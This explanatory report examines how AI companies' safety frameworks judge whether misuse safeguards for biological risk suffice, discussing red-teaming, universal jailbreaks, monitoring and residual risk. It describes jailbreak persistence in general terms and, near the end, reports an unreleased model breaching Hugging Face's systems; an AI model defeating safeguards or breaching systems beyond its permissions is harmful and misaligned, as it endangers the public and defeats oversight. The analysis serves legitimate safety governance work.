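# How frontier-risk teams at AI companies came to judge whether misuse safeguards suffice

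## Why a capability test was no longer enough

Frontier-risk teams at AI companies assess whether their company's most capable models could enable catastrophic harm, such as a biological attack or a crippling cyberattack. In 2023 and early 2024, they mostly assessed whether a model was capable enough to be dangerous. If it wasn't, the company could release it without proving much about the protections around it. As models came closer to dangerous levels of ability, the teams also had to judge whether those protections, called misuse safeguards, kept the risk low enough for release. Deciding that they do is a sufficiency judgment, and it requires different evidence from a capability test.

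Biology is the usual example. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has pointed out that every frontier AI company's safety framework mentions biological risk. Suppose someone who has taken an introductory biology course wants to cause mass harm with a known pathogen and asks a chatbot for help. This scenario is a threat model, a description of who might cause a harm, by what route and with what help from the model. Uplift is how much the model raises this person's chance of success compared with a search engine, a textbook or some other tool.

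A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which a company's framework requires stronger protection. The beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2023) set one such threshold at a model that gives anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough extra help to create a biological or chemical threat. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar threshold for a model that significantly enables a non-expert to develop known biological threats, and the person in the example fits both descriptions.

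### The first teams and their tests

In July 2023 Anthropic published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, an account of its early biology work. Over six months, its staff and outside biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours probing a model for harmful biological information. The experts used a private interface without the usual monitoring and enforcement, and they learned to jailbreak the model, or get around its training to refuse. They found that it could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level, though infrequently in most areas. Anthropic judged the help to a bad actor "likely small today" but growing fast, and thought the danger could become real within two to three years. It was then building up a permanent group for this work, the Frontier Red Team.

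OpenAI announced its own group, Preparedness, in October 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* said the team, led by Aleksander Madry, would bring together capability assessment, evaluations and internal red-teaming (testing by people or programs that act as attackers). Two months later, the beta framework made the team responsible for evaluating versions of each model that were fine-tuned for the misuse in question and had no mitigations in place.

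Google DeepMind's 2024 framework sets a testing schedule but names no dedicated team. Lewis Ho, Rohin Shah and their colleagues planned to test models each time their effective compute (a measure combining model size, data and algorithmic progress) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. They meant these "early warning evaluations" to detect danger while there was still a buffer before a model reached the dangerous level.

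The companies had also considered safeguards. Anthropic (2023), in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, sorted models into AI Safety Levels and promised not to deploy a model at the third level, ASL-3, until thorough red-teaming had found no risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would deploy a model only if its risk, measured with mitigations in place, was "medium" or below. Google outlined levels of deployment measures and called the highest an open research problem. But Anthropic placed Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at the second level because it did not yet appear to present a significant risk of catastrophe. The question of whether safeguards were sufficient had been written down by September 2023, but no company had yet had to answer it for a model.

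OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped people with research tasks involved in creating a biological threat. OpenAI considered it the largest human trial of the period. Researchers recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people with at least one university biology course. A random half of each group could use only the internet, while the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone did five tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat, and graders who did not know who had used the model marked the answers out of ten. GPT-4 raised mean accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the others. Neither gain was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that the model gave at most a mild uplift.

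That result is less reassuring than it sounds. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants, the study could detect only very large effects. Participants also had just five hours and a model without browsing or other tools. Only the experts received a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students, who most resemble the person in the example, did not, so the study can't separate the effect of GPT-4's knowledge on their small gain from the effect of its refusals.

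### The inability argument

Clymer and colleagues, in *Safety Cases* (2024), gave the reasoning behind such tests a name and a structure. A developer who makes an inability argument claims that a model could not cause unacceptable harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. Applied to the biological example, the premises run roughly as follows:

1. Testers have identified the ways in which someone could use an unrestricted model to cause the harm.
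2. They have designed safe stand-ins, called proxy tasks, such that a model that fails them cannot give the dangerous help. Nobody tests a model by having a novice make a weapon; testers ask it questions about the work instead.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer fine-tunes it to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will go on failing for as long as it is in use, whatever it learns and however people modify it.
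6. The testers are about as good as real attackers at finding ways to cause harm.

The argument was convenient because, if all six hold, the novice gets no dangerous help whether or not the model refuses or anyone is watching. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed that developers were largely relying on inability arguments to assure safety, sometimes without spelling them out. The argument also let developers test less. If a model cannot help with the easiest route to a harm, it is unlikely to help with a harder one, so in Goemans and colleagues' template for cyberattacks, the developer tests the easiest routes.

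Only premise 3 is a direct measurement. The others are judgments about how far to trust that measurement, and they can be fairly weak when the margin is wide. If a model gets nearly every question wrong, a little hidden ability or a clever new prompt is unlikely to matter, but both matter more as scores rise.

The companies' own records show how weak some of these premises were. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, published on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. This bears on premise 4. In one area, its tests were not explicitly designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy required, and its methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence, which bears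 on premise 5. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was minimal, which was reasonable for models well below the capability threshold but would not be for a model close to it.

Premise 3 fails at the threshold, because the model starts to pass the proxy tasks. Passing them does not prove that the model could take a novice all the way to a weapon. Failure on the tasks is evidence of inability, but success on written questions is poor evidence of success in a laboratory, and OpenAI noted in its 2024 trial that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. A team whose model passes therefore cannot show that the model is safe on capability grounds, or that it is dangerous.

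Developers can restore premise 3 for a time by building harder tests, such as studies with real laboratory work. But each round costs more, and the models keep improving. Clymer and colleagues rated capability evaluations strong on practicality and as evidence, but weak on scalability, because a model able to do half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous abilities.

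In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* that until then "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. Its evaluations had shown that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks. OpenAI expected this to change soon, and wrote that it would need reliable safeguards and more planning than measuring capabilities requires. This is about the best evidence there could be of what the company had been relying on. It is weaker evidence that the earlier models were in fact harmless, because that depends on the same tests. OpenAI also called any one-time measurement of a model's abilities a lower bound, which is hard to reconcile with much confidence in premises 4 and 5.

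### Why "we cannot rule it out" is enough

The question of whether safeguards suffice can arise before a company has established that its model is dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, so a developer that can no longer argue that its model is unable to help a novice do harm must find another justification for releasing it. For misuse, the obvious replacement is what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument: the model may well be able to help the novice, but the measures around it prevent the help from getting through.

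The company frameworks work similarly. Google requires a response plan when a model passes its early warning tests, which should happen before the model reaches the dangerous level. OpenAI committed in 2025 to starting work on safeguards once a system looked likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding that it had. Proof that a model is dangerous would have to come from an attack or from an experiment that no one should run.

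This caution can burden students and vaccine researchers, because the knowledge that would help the novice also helps them. If the model turns out not to have the feared ability, the safeguards would restrict them for no benefit. Google acknowledged that misuse can be hard to tell apart from beneficial use. I do not think this makes a capability test enough, but it is a reason to choose safeguards with care.

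The same difficulty has since appeared outside misuse. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already committed to writing a risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on whether a model had crossed the threshold.

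### Misuse safeguards and the risk they leave

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops or deters people from getting seriously harmful help from a deployed model. Refusal training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. Developers can filter hazardous material out of the training data, or make the model unlearn it afterwards, so that a jailbreak can extract less of it. Separate AI models called classifiers scan questions and answers in real time and can block either.

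Monitoring is slower but more thorough. In Anthropic's October 2024 plan, a model that needs little compute could scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger model, and human reviewers could handle the difficult cases. Staff can then ban the novice's account, and identity checks make it harder to open another. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, a rapid-response team retrains the classifiers against it. Under vetted access, the company relaxes its safeguards only for users whose trustworthiness and purpose it has checked, such as a laboratory working on vaccines.

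Residual risk is the risk that remains with all these safeguards in place. Here it is the chance that the novice gets past the refusals and classifiers, avoids detection for long enough, and gets help without which they would have failed.

OpenAI first planned to measure whether its safeguards were sufficient by running the same capability evaluations on the model with and without mitigations. In 2025 the company called this approach flawed and replaced it with an assessment of each safeguard. A model that refuses every question in a fixed test will score close to zero, even if a patient attacker could persuade it to answer in an afternoon, and the score doesn't reflect account bans or human review.

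### Framework versions, 2023 to 2026

- Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy: 1.0 (September 19, 2023); 2.0 (October 15, 2024); 2.1 (March 31, 2025); 2.2 (May 14, 2025); 3.0 (February 24, 2026); 3.1 (April 2, 2026); 3.2 (April 29, 2026); 3.3 (May 26, 2026)
- OpenAI, Preparedness Framework: Beta (December 18, 2023); 2 (April 15, 2025)
- Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework: 1.0 (May 2024); 2.0 (February 2025); 3.0 (September 2025)

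## What the company frameworks count as sufficient safeguards

Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each made judging whether misuse safeguards suffice part of their frameworks. Anthropic listed seven things it would have to show. OpenAI described three claims, any one of which could rule out a route to harm. Google DeepMind required a safety case but left its contents largely unspecified. All three accepted that some risk would remain, but none quantified it.

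### Anthropic's seven criteria

Anthropic keeps a model under a baseline, the ASL-2 Standard, as long as it can show that the model falls well short of the company's capability thresholds. Under this standard, Anthropic trains the model to refuse harmful requests, uses automated systems to detect misuse, and offers a bounty for universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer most harmful requests in a domain.

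The novice in the biology example falls under Anthropic's CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) threshold. A model reaches this threshold when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain one of these weapons and use it. If Anthropic cannot show that a model is below this threshold, the ASL-3 Deployment Standard applies, and the company must show that its measures withstand persistent attempts at misuse.

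Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in version 2.1, has seven criteria for this. The changelog records no change to them since version 2.0 of October 2024. Anthropic has to satisfy all seven:

1. Threat modeling. Anthropic must make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways in which someone could catastrophically misuse the deployed system, and it must revise the map over time. The other criteria depend on this one, because nobody tests a defense against an attack they have not thought of.
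2. Defense in depth. The company must build several layers, each designed to catch attempts that slipped past the layer before. A novice who talks the model out of refusing should still run into a classifier, and then into monitoring.
3. Red-teaming. Testers must demonstrate that attackers with realistic access and resources are "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" seriously dangerous help from any generally accessible system. Help counts as seriously dangerous if it greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe, compared with other available tools.
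4. Rapid remediation. Anthropic must show that it will find and fix jailbreaks and other compromises soon enough that the system as a whole does not meaningfully add to an attacker's ability. Its examples are fast patching, a way to alert law enforcement and keeping whatever logs this work needs.
5. Monitoring. The company must write down in advance what evidence would show that the system is running within the accepted range of risk, and then check its performance at reasonable intervals. It might do so by studying what its jailbreak bounties turn up or by searching past conversations for misuse.
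6. Trusted users. Anthropic must set criteria for giving some users a version with weaker safeguards. It must also demonstrate that other controls, such as vetting, secure access and logging, provide an equivalent level of assurance.
7. Third-party environments. The company must document how its models will meet the other criteria when they run on a partner's platform, which may have different safeguards.

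Safeguards can still meet the red-teaming criterion after a single successful jailbreak. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a tester who extracts one useful answer after a week of work has not shown that the novice could get reliable help with every step. But Anthropic does not define "consistently" or "greatly", and members of a team could reasonably disagree about whether, for example, a jailbreak that works on half of all questions fits those terms.

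The comparison with other available tools also makes the criterion easier to satisfy over time. Anthropic decides whether a model has reached CBRN-3 by comparing it with the online resources of 2023, so that the company can see how much risk the current generation of models creates. The red-teaming criterion has no fixed date, so the extra help that a jailbreak yields can shrink as rival models and public tools improve, even while the model stays above the capability threshold. Anthropic does not explain why it treats the two comparisons differently.

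In a footnote, Anthropic declines to specify how many hours red-teamers should spend, what access they should have or what result would count as a failure, because a principled threshold depends on other factors, such as how good the monitoring is and how fast the company can respond to a jailbreak. Anthropic also thinks there that a model may be unable to pass red-teaming if the company releases its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or lets untrusted users fine-tune it without moderation, since fine-tuning probably removes safeguards with little effort. A separate security standard covers theft of the weights, since a thief who runs a stolen copy faces no classifiers or account bans.

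Anthropic sets out its evidence in a Safeguards Report, where it must make an affirmative case that it has met the standard. If it cannot, it may use interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as blocking some responses or switching to a less capable model for questions about biology. If it cannot do that either, it must withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold, though it expected to do so only rarely. It must also revisit and renew each approval at least once a year.

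This is looser than the 2023 policy, which required red-teaming to find no risk of catastrophe. The company explained in the changelog that it wanted to specify outcomes instead of techniques, so that it could change its safeguards as understanding improved. The requirements also now depend on who gets access. General release still requires intensive red-teaming, while internal use and release to sufficiently trusted users require access controls and monitoring.

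### OpenAI's three claims

OpenAI starts from the ways a harm could happen. Its deployment standard applies to models with "High" capability. In biology, this means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

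The company chooses safeguards in three steps. Staff first identify the plausible ways the harm could occur in the proposed deployment. They then match each of these with existing safeguards or new ones to build. Finally, for each safeguard, they choose a way to measure how well it works and set an efficacy threshold it must meet.

According to an appendix, OpenAI can argue that the safeguards against malicious users are good enough by showing that at least one of three claims sufficiently addresses every plausible known route to severe harm.

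The robustness claim is that users cannot get the dangerous ability out of the model. The company might have trained the model to refuse, removed its hazardous knowledge, or hardened it against jailbreaks. Evidence could come from automated and expert red-teaming that records how often attackers with given resources succeed, from public jailbreak bounties and benchmarks, or from the number of jailbreaks found in earlier deployments.

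Under the usage monitoring claim, OpenAI allows that the model may help an attacker, but argues that automated systems and human reviewers will stop or catch the attacker before the misuse reaches an unacceptable scale. Testers can measure how many attacks the monitors catch and how many of their alarms are false. They can also measure how long the company takes to patch a known jailbreak and how many accounts an attacker can open without detection.

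The argument for trust-based access is that the people who get the model will not use it to cause the harm in question. Identity checks and established customer relationships support this argument, as does widening access gradually while watching for abuse.

In the biology example, the novice might jailbreak the public chat application, pose as a small company to buy API access, or steal a password from a vaccine laboratory that has a less restricted version of the model. OpenAI could address the jailbreak with robustness and the sham company with monitoring. Trust in the laboratory's staff would not extend to someone who stole their password, so the stolen account needs its own safeguard.

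The rule leaves OpenAI some latitude. OpenAI wrote that it "can" establish sufficiency in this way, and it described the appendix as illustrative, not a definitive checklist. The claims need to cover only known routes, and each claim must address its route "sufficiently", a word that the main requirement also uses without defining.

OpenAI adopted the idea of a Safeguards Report in parallel with Anthropic. Under its framework the report should include:

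- the identified ways in which severe harm could happen in this deployment, with the safeguards and security controls that correspond to each;
- details of how effective those safeguards are;
- an assessment of the residual risk of severe harm;
- any notable limitations of the information.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, considers this report together with the model's capability level, the threat model and the risk that other companies' deployments already pose. It can recommend release, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose changes. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

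OpenAI expected to reuse many safeguards, so most deployments would need little new testing. This is sensible when a new model resembles the last one, but it means that a judgment about one model can be the basis for deploying several later ones. A deployment needed a new assessment if a change, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing weights, meant that the existing report no longer reasonably applied. OpenAI also committed to reviewing its safeguards if it found reasonable evidence that they were not working as expected.

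### Google DeepMind's safety case

In February 2025 Google replaced the tiered deployment measures in its 2024 framework with a single procedure for every model that reaches a critical capability level (its term for a capability threshold) in a misuse domain. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says Google made the change because all critical capabilities warranted the more thorough process, which suggests that the earlier framework had not required it for all of them.

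Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework (2025) has a three-step procedure. Developers build safeguards while writing a safety case, testing the safeguards and studying the threats as they go. A corporate governance body then reviews the case, and general release can follow only if it finds the case adequate. After release, the company keeps updating the case through red-teaming and revisions to its threat models. If available safeguards might not be enough, the company's plan may include pausing deployment or further development.

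Google DeepMind said little in February about what would make a safety case adequate. It mentioned the likelihood and consequences of misuse as examples of what the case should consider. Version 3.0, in September 2025, was more informative. Google listed five kinds of evidence that a safety case could take into account:

- how far the safeguards have reduced the risk;
- how likely misuse is and what it would lead to, including the chance that someone gets around the safeguards or that the model's abilities improve after the assessment;
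- the scope of the deployment, since a small private release may pose much less risk than a public one;
- what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers protect them;
- how often people have attempted such misuse before, and how severe it was.

The company would count its safeguards as adequate if the evidence suggested that they had reduced the increase in the likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level, but it did not define "acceptable". It wrote that its assessments would often involve some subjective analysis, and that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". The September version also extended the review from general release to external deployments.

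Google revised the standard again on April 17, 2026. Version 3.1 added tracked capability levels, which sit below the critical ones and cover significant but not severe harm. In biology, a model reaches the tracked level when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks on that smaller scale. Models at either level now need a residual risk assessment, and those at a critical level also need a safety case. Google therefore has to judge its safeguards on some models that it would previously have considered safe because of their limited capabilities.

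A smaller change in Google's wording may matter as much. In September, its example of good evidence was a test showing that safeguards had substantially reduced the risk. By April, the example was tests implying that attackers are unlikely to get around the safeguards at all. A safeguard that stops nine attempts in ten makes a large relative difference, but a patient attacker may still get through by trying repeatedly. The new example describes stronger evidence, although Google still presents it as one factor that an assessment "could" consider.

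Version 3.1 also lets Google skip the usual capability assessment when it gives a model to a small number of trusted testers. The responsible governance function can accept the residual risk of such a release, with a safety case if the model has reached a critical level.

### When a rival's safeguards are weaker

All three companies consider marginal risk, the risk that a deployment adds to what other systems and tools already pose. If a novice can get the same help from another company's chatbot, strict safeguards on this one may do little to prevent an attack while hindering vaccine researchers. The companies differ in what they must do before acting on this reasoning.

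OpenAI has the most detailed clause. It applies if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only on three conditions:

1. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
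2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate that claim.

OpenAI included the third condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but it still lets the company lower its safeguards to just above those of the weakest rival. If several developers followed the same clause, they could all settle at that level, and a rival that releases its weights openly may have almost no safeguards. Protection would then depend mainly on the first condition, which OpenAI assesses itself.

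It is also unclear when the clause applies. The Safety Advisory Group routinely considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments when it decides whether safeguards suffice. OpenAI does not explain how this differs from an adjustment it would have to announce. On one reading, a rival's release could lead the group to judge the same safeguards sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering the requirement.

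Anthropic has a shorter provision in a footnote. It might lower its own requirements if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures and in a way that poses a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Anthropic does not promise to remain more protective than the other developer, but it can lower its requirements before that developer's model is released, which OpenAI's clause appears not to allow.

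If other models are similarly capable and have few mitigations, Google treats that as evidence that its own release probably adds little risk. Its framework does not require it to make a public announcement in that case or to keep its safeguards stronger than those of its rivals.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published on the forum LessWrong and in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, welcomed the marginal-risk section. Its author did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but thought a public promise to do so was better than none. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate, if they ever were. That is an advantage over Google's approach, under which a rival's weak safeguards can affect the decision without outsiders learning of it.

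### One model under three standards

Suppose a company has a model that all three frameworks would place at their biology threshold. It plans to offer the model to the public in a chat application, with refusal training, classifiers and monitoring. After 300 hours, expert testers find one universal jailbreak, and it produces accurate answers. The monitoring system flags conversations that use it within a day, staff ban the account, and engineers retrain the classifiers within a week. No other company sells a comparable model. (The figures are invented.)

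Under Anthropic's standard, the jailbreak makes it doubtful that the company meets the red-teaming criterion. Anthropic's threshold covers attackers with funding and up to a year, who could buy help or keep trying. The company would therefore have a stronger argument if it claimed that bans and repairs would stop these attackers from using the jailbreak consistently than if it claimed that a novice could not manage 300 hours of expert work. It would need evidence that a banned user could not open another account and continue until the jailbreak was fixed.

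OpenAI would have trouble claiming robustness for this route and would probably rely on usage monitoring. That claim would depend on whether the novice could get enough help in a day, or in several days across several accounts, to cause severe harm. It looks good if the project takes months of questions and laboratory work, but much worse if the novice needs only one answer to get past a step.

Google would use the same facts in a safety case and ask whether releasing the model would increase the likelihood of severe harm by more than an acceptable amount. All three companies could plausibly approve the model, but their verdicts would start to differ if one of the facts changed. The table below gives the likely results under version 2.1 of Anthropic's framework, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.1 of Google's.

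| Changed fact | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find no jailbreak, but the company has no usage monitoring | Probably fails, because the company has no good way to spot and repair later jailbreaks | Could pass on robustness alone | Could pass, since monitoring is one optional measure among several |
| A partner also offers the model on its own platform, without monitoring | Fails unless the company documents another way to meet every criterion there | Fails unless robustness or trust covers this new route | Depends on how much risk the extra deployment adds |
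| A rival releases an equally capable model that has only refusal training | Easier to pass, because the jailbreak now adds less to what other tools offer | May relax its requirements, but only under the three conditions | Easier to pass, with no conditions |
| Only vetted vaccine laboratories get the model, without classifiers | Passes if other controls give equivalent assurance | Could pass on trust alone | Easier to pass, because the release is small and private |
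| The company publishes the weights | Probably fails | Fails unless robustness survives fine-tuning by strangers | Could pass, though the case for the deployment safeguards would be hard to make |

These are interpretations of the texts, and the people who apply the texts could decide differently. The first row shows the clearest difference in design. Anthropic requires all of its criteria to be met, so an excellent result on one cannot make up for the absence of another. OpenAI lets a single strong claim cover a route. This avoids adding measures that contribute nothing, but it leaves no second line of defense if red-teamers miss something, as they sometimes do. However, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes its Safeguards Reports as consistent with defense in depth, so in practice the company may well ask for more than one claim.

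The last row depends on an exception in Google's framework, which lets Google accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. Google must still bring the residual risk of misuse to an acceptable level, which would be difficult once anyone could remove the safeguards. Neither Anthropic's standard nor OpenAI's has a comparable exception.

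### The missing level of assurance

The LessWrong critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new framework more sensible than the old one and accepted all three claims as valid ways to prevent misuse. It objected that OpenAI did not indicate how sure it had to be. Requiring safeguards to sufficiently minimize a risk just means requiring them to be good enough, which would be true of any dangerous capability at any level. The critique therefore concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

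A company could make the robustness claim after its testers failed for ten hours or for ten thousand, because the framework does not specify how much testing is enough. The critic found the same problem in the biology threshold, since OpenAI does not specify whether a model must enable 0.01 percent of novices to create a threat or all of them. Together, these gaps let a team choose both when the standard applies and what satisfies it.

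The critic also doubted OpenAI's suggestion to use the number of jailbreaks found in past deployments as evidence. A low number is weak evidence that one sophisticated team couldn't repeatedly jailbreak a new model. The count would be more useful for harms that require a hundred different teams to misuse the model, where a few successes are tolerable.

OpenAI, however, announced that the update brought "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize a risk. This is partly true, since staff now have to trace each route to harm and measure each safeguard instead of re-running capability tests. But these requirements cover how to reach the judgment and don't determine how much risk the company may accept.

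The best reply is Anthropic's point, in a footnote on red-teaming, that the right pass mark depends on monitoring and on the speed of repair. For example, an expert might jailbreak one service in 40 hours, but the company notices within an hour and fixes the hole the same day. Another service might take 400 hours to jailbreak, but then nobody notices for three months. A pass mark of 100 hours would reject the first service and approve the second, even though the second gives a novice far more help.

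That is a good argument against a universal score for red-teaming, but it doesn't address the critic's request for a level of assurance for the safeguards as a whole. A company could state the largest acceptable chance that a determined novice gets decisive help within a year, then meet that limit with any mix of robustness, monitoring and repair. But nobody can measure that chance directly. Google expects to rely on expert estimates for some of the quantities involved, and a precise limit could make those estimates seem more reliable than they are.

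A more modest option is that the companies could publish their criteria for sufficient safeguards before they test. OpenAI already has to choose an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, and Anthropic already has to specify in advance what evidence would show that its system is within the accepted range. OpenAI promises to release information about its safeguards for models beyond the High threshold, and Anthropic promises summaries of its Safeguards Reports, but neither commits to publishing its criteria before testing. An outsider who reads a favorable result therefore cannot tell whether the company set the criteria before or after it saw the result.

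The critic was fairly unworried about the consequences for biology and cyberattacks, at least for models that a company serves from its own computers, because small-scale misuse would probably come first, someone would notice, and the company could withdraw the model. This seems too optimistic for biology. OpenAI tracks only harms that are immediate or that no one can feasibly remedy, and the harm from an attack with a contagious pathogen could be both, so there might be no clear sign that the safeguards had failed until the catastrophe happened.

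The objection also applies to Anthropic, which aims for "acceptable levels" of risk, and to Google, which aims for an "acceptable level". Neither phrase is more exact than OpenAI's. Anthropic's seven criteria constrain the company more, because an outsider can check whether a Safeguards Report addresses all of them, but Anthropic still decides whether it addresses them well enough.

### What changed in 2026

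Anthropic made the largest change. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic based this change partly on its experience with ASL-3. It reported that it had developed better classifiers because of the deployment standard, and that the standard had proved feasible at reasonable cost. It doubted that the same would hold for higher levels, where the protections it had in mind might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. It could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

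The new policy's two main instruments are a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months with some redactions. The Roadmap contains public goals for safeguards, security and other areas. Anthropic will grade its own progress on these goals, but they are not hard commitments. One goal is to develop a way of red-teaming its systems that outperforms the hundreds of people in its bug bounty program combined. Each Risk Report explains how capabilities, threat models and safeguards fit together, assesses the overall level of risk and addresses any gap between Anthropic's protections and what it recommends for the industry. Outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances.

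For misuse, this shifts some of the emphasis from meeting a standard to explaining a risk. Outsiders learn more from a published account of the overall risk than from a declaration that the company has met its criteria, and such an account partly answers the complaint that nobody states how much risk remains. But a company can honestly describe a gap in its safeguards and still deploy the model. The 2025 policy, at least on paper, required Anthropic to restrict a model if the company could not show that its safeguards met the standard.

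OpenAI's standard for misuse stayed the same for most of the year. On May 28, 2026, it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explaining how its practices align with legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Then, in August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the decision came after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It also followed OpenAI's finding that Astra, another upcoming model, might have reached the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards during development at that level, but in April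 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified them.

The rewrite may change when OpenAI must judge whether its safeguards suffice. For High capability in biology, the 2025 framework ties the question of misuse to external deployment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 18, describes work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment across all stages of training. Much of that work concerns what a model might do by itself during testing, which the three claims about malicious users were never meant to cover. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early October 2026, so the April 2025 version remains its public standard for misuse safeguards.

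## Red-teaming safeguards to show they are hard to defeat

OpenAI at first planned to judge its safeguards by repeating its capability tests with the mitigations in place. This rule, from its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), still applied when the *o3-mini system card* came out in January 2025. It made little difference for o3-mini, because the Safety Advisory Group had recommended rating the model as medium risk even before mitigations, which was low enough for release. OpenAI dropped the approach as flawed that April.

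### Why the second capability test misleads

In the change log for its new framework, OpenAI did not explain the flaw, but arithmetic shows much of it. Suppose a model with safeguards gives a dangerous answer once in every 100 attempts. It would score about 1 percent on a capability test and look harmless. But the novice in the biology example can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that every one fails is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, so the novice has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

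| Independent attempts | Chance of at least one success if 1% of attempts work | Chance if 0.1% work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

A safeguard that is ten times better forces an attacker to make about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps, especially if someone is watching for repeated attempts, but it may not be much of an obstacle to a patient attacker who automates the attempts.

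The 63 percent figure assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. If the 1 percent comes from a single badly guarded question, repeating the other 99 will achieve nothing, and 63 percent is too high. But attackers also learn from each refusal and keep whatever works, which would make 63 percent too low. A team cannot tell from a score on a fixed set of questions whether the figure is too high or too low.

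The questions are also a problem because experts write them plainly to find out what a model knows, while an attacker looks for some other way to ask. OpenAI had anticipated part of this in its beta framework, which told staff to look for the "worst known case" with mitigations in place. However, the attack most likely to get through is one that nobody at the company knows about yet.

Capability evaluators want to see everything an attacker could get out of a model, so under OpenAI's 2025 framework they test a version that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best available tools. Safeguard testers instead try to get dangerous help from the product with its protections switched on. The useful result is how much time, money and skill they needed to get that help, or how much they used without getting any.

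Both kinds of test produce reassuring results when testers make only a half-hearted effort. But safeguard results also go out of date once engineers fix the flaw that a tester found, because they describe the old system. The tester then has to start again on the new one.

### Five steps for testing a safeguard

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had been attacking the models' safeguards as well as measuring their capabilities. It drew on that experience to propose a five-step procedure for developers in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, written before it changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025. A developer could apply the steps to the novice as follows.

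The developer begins by stating what its safeguards must achieve. It can usually derive this from its framework or usage policy, but it must turn a rule about users into a requirement for the system. For example, "Users may not seek help with biological weapons" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from getting help with biological weapons". The Institute also recommends specifying the attackers and any assumptions about them. In this example, the developer might assume an attacker with a basic science degree, a small budget and six months available.

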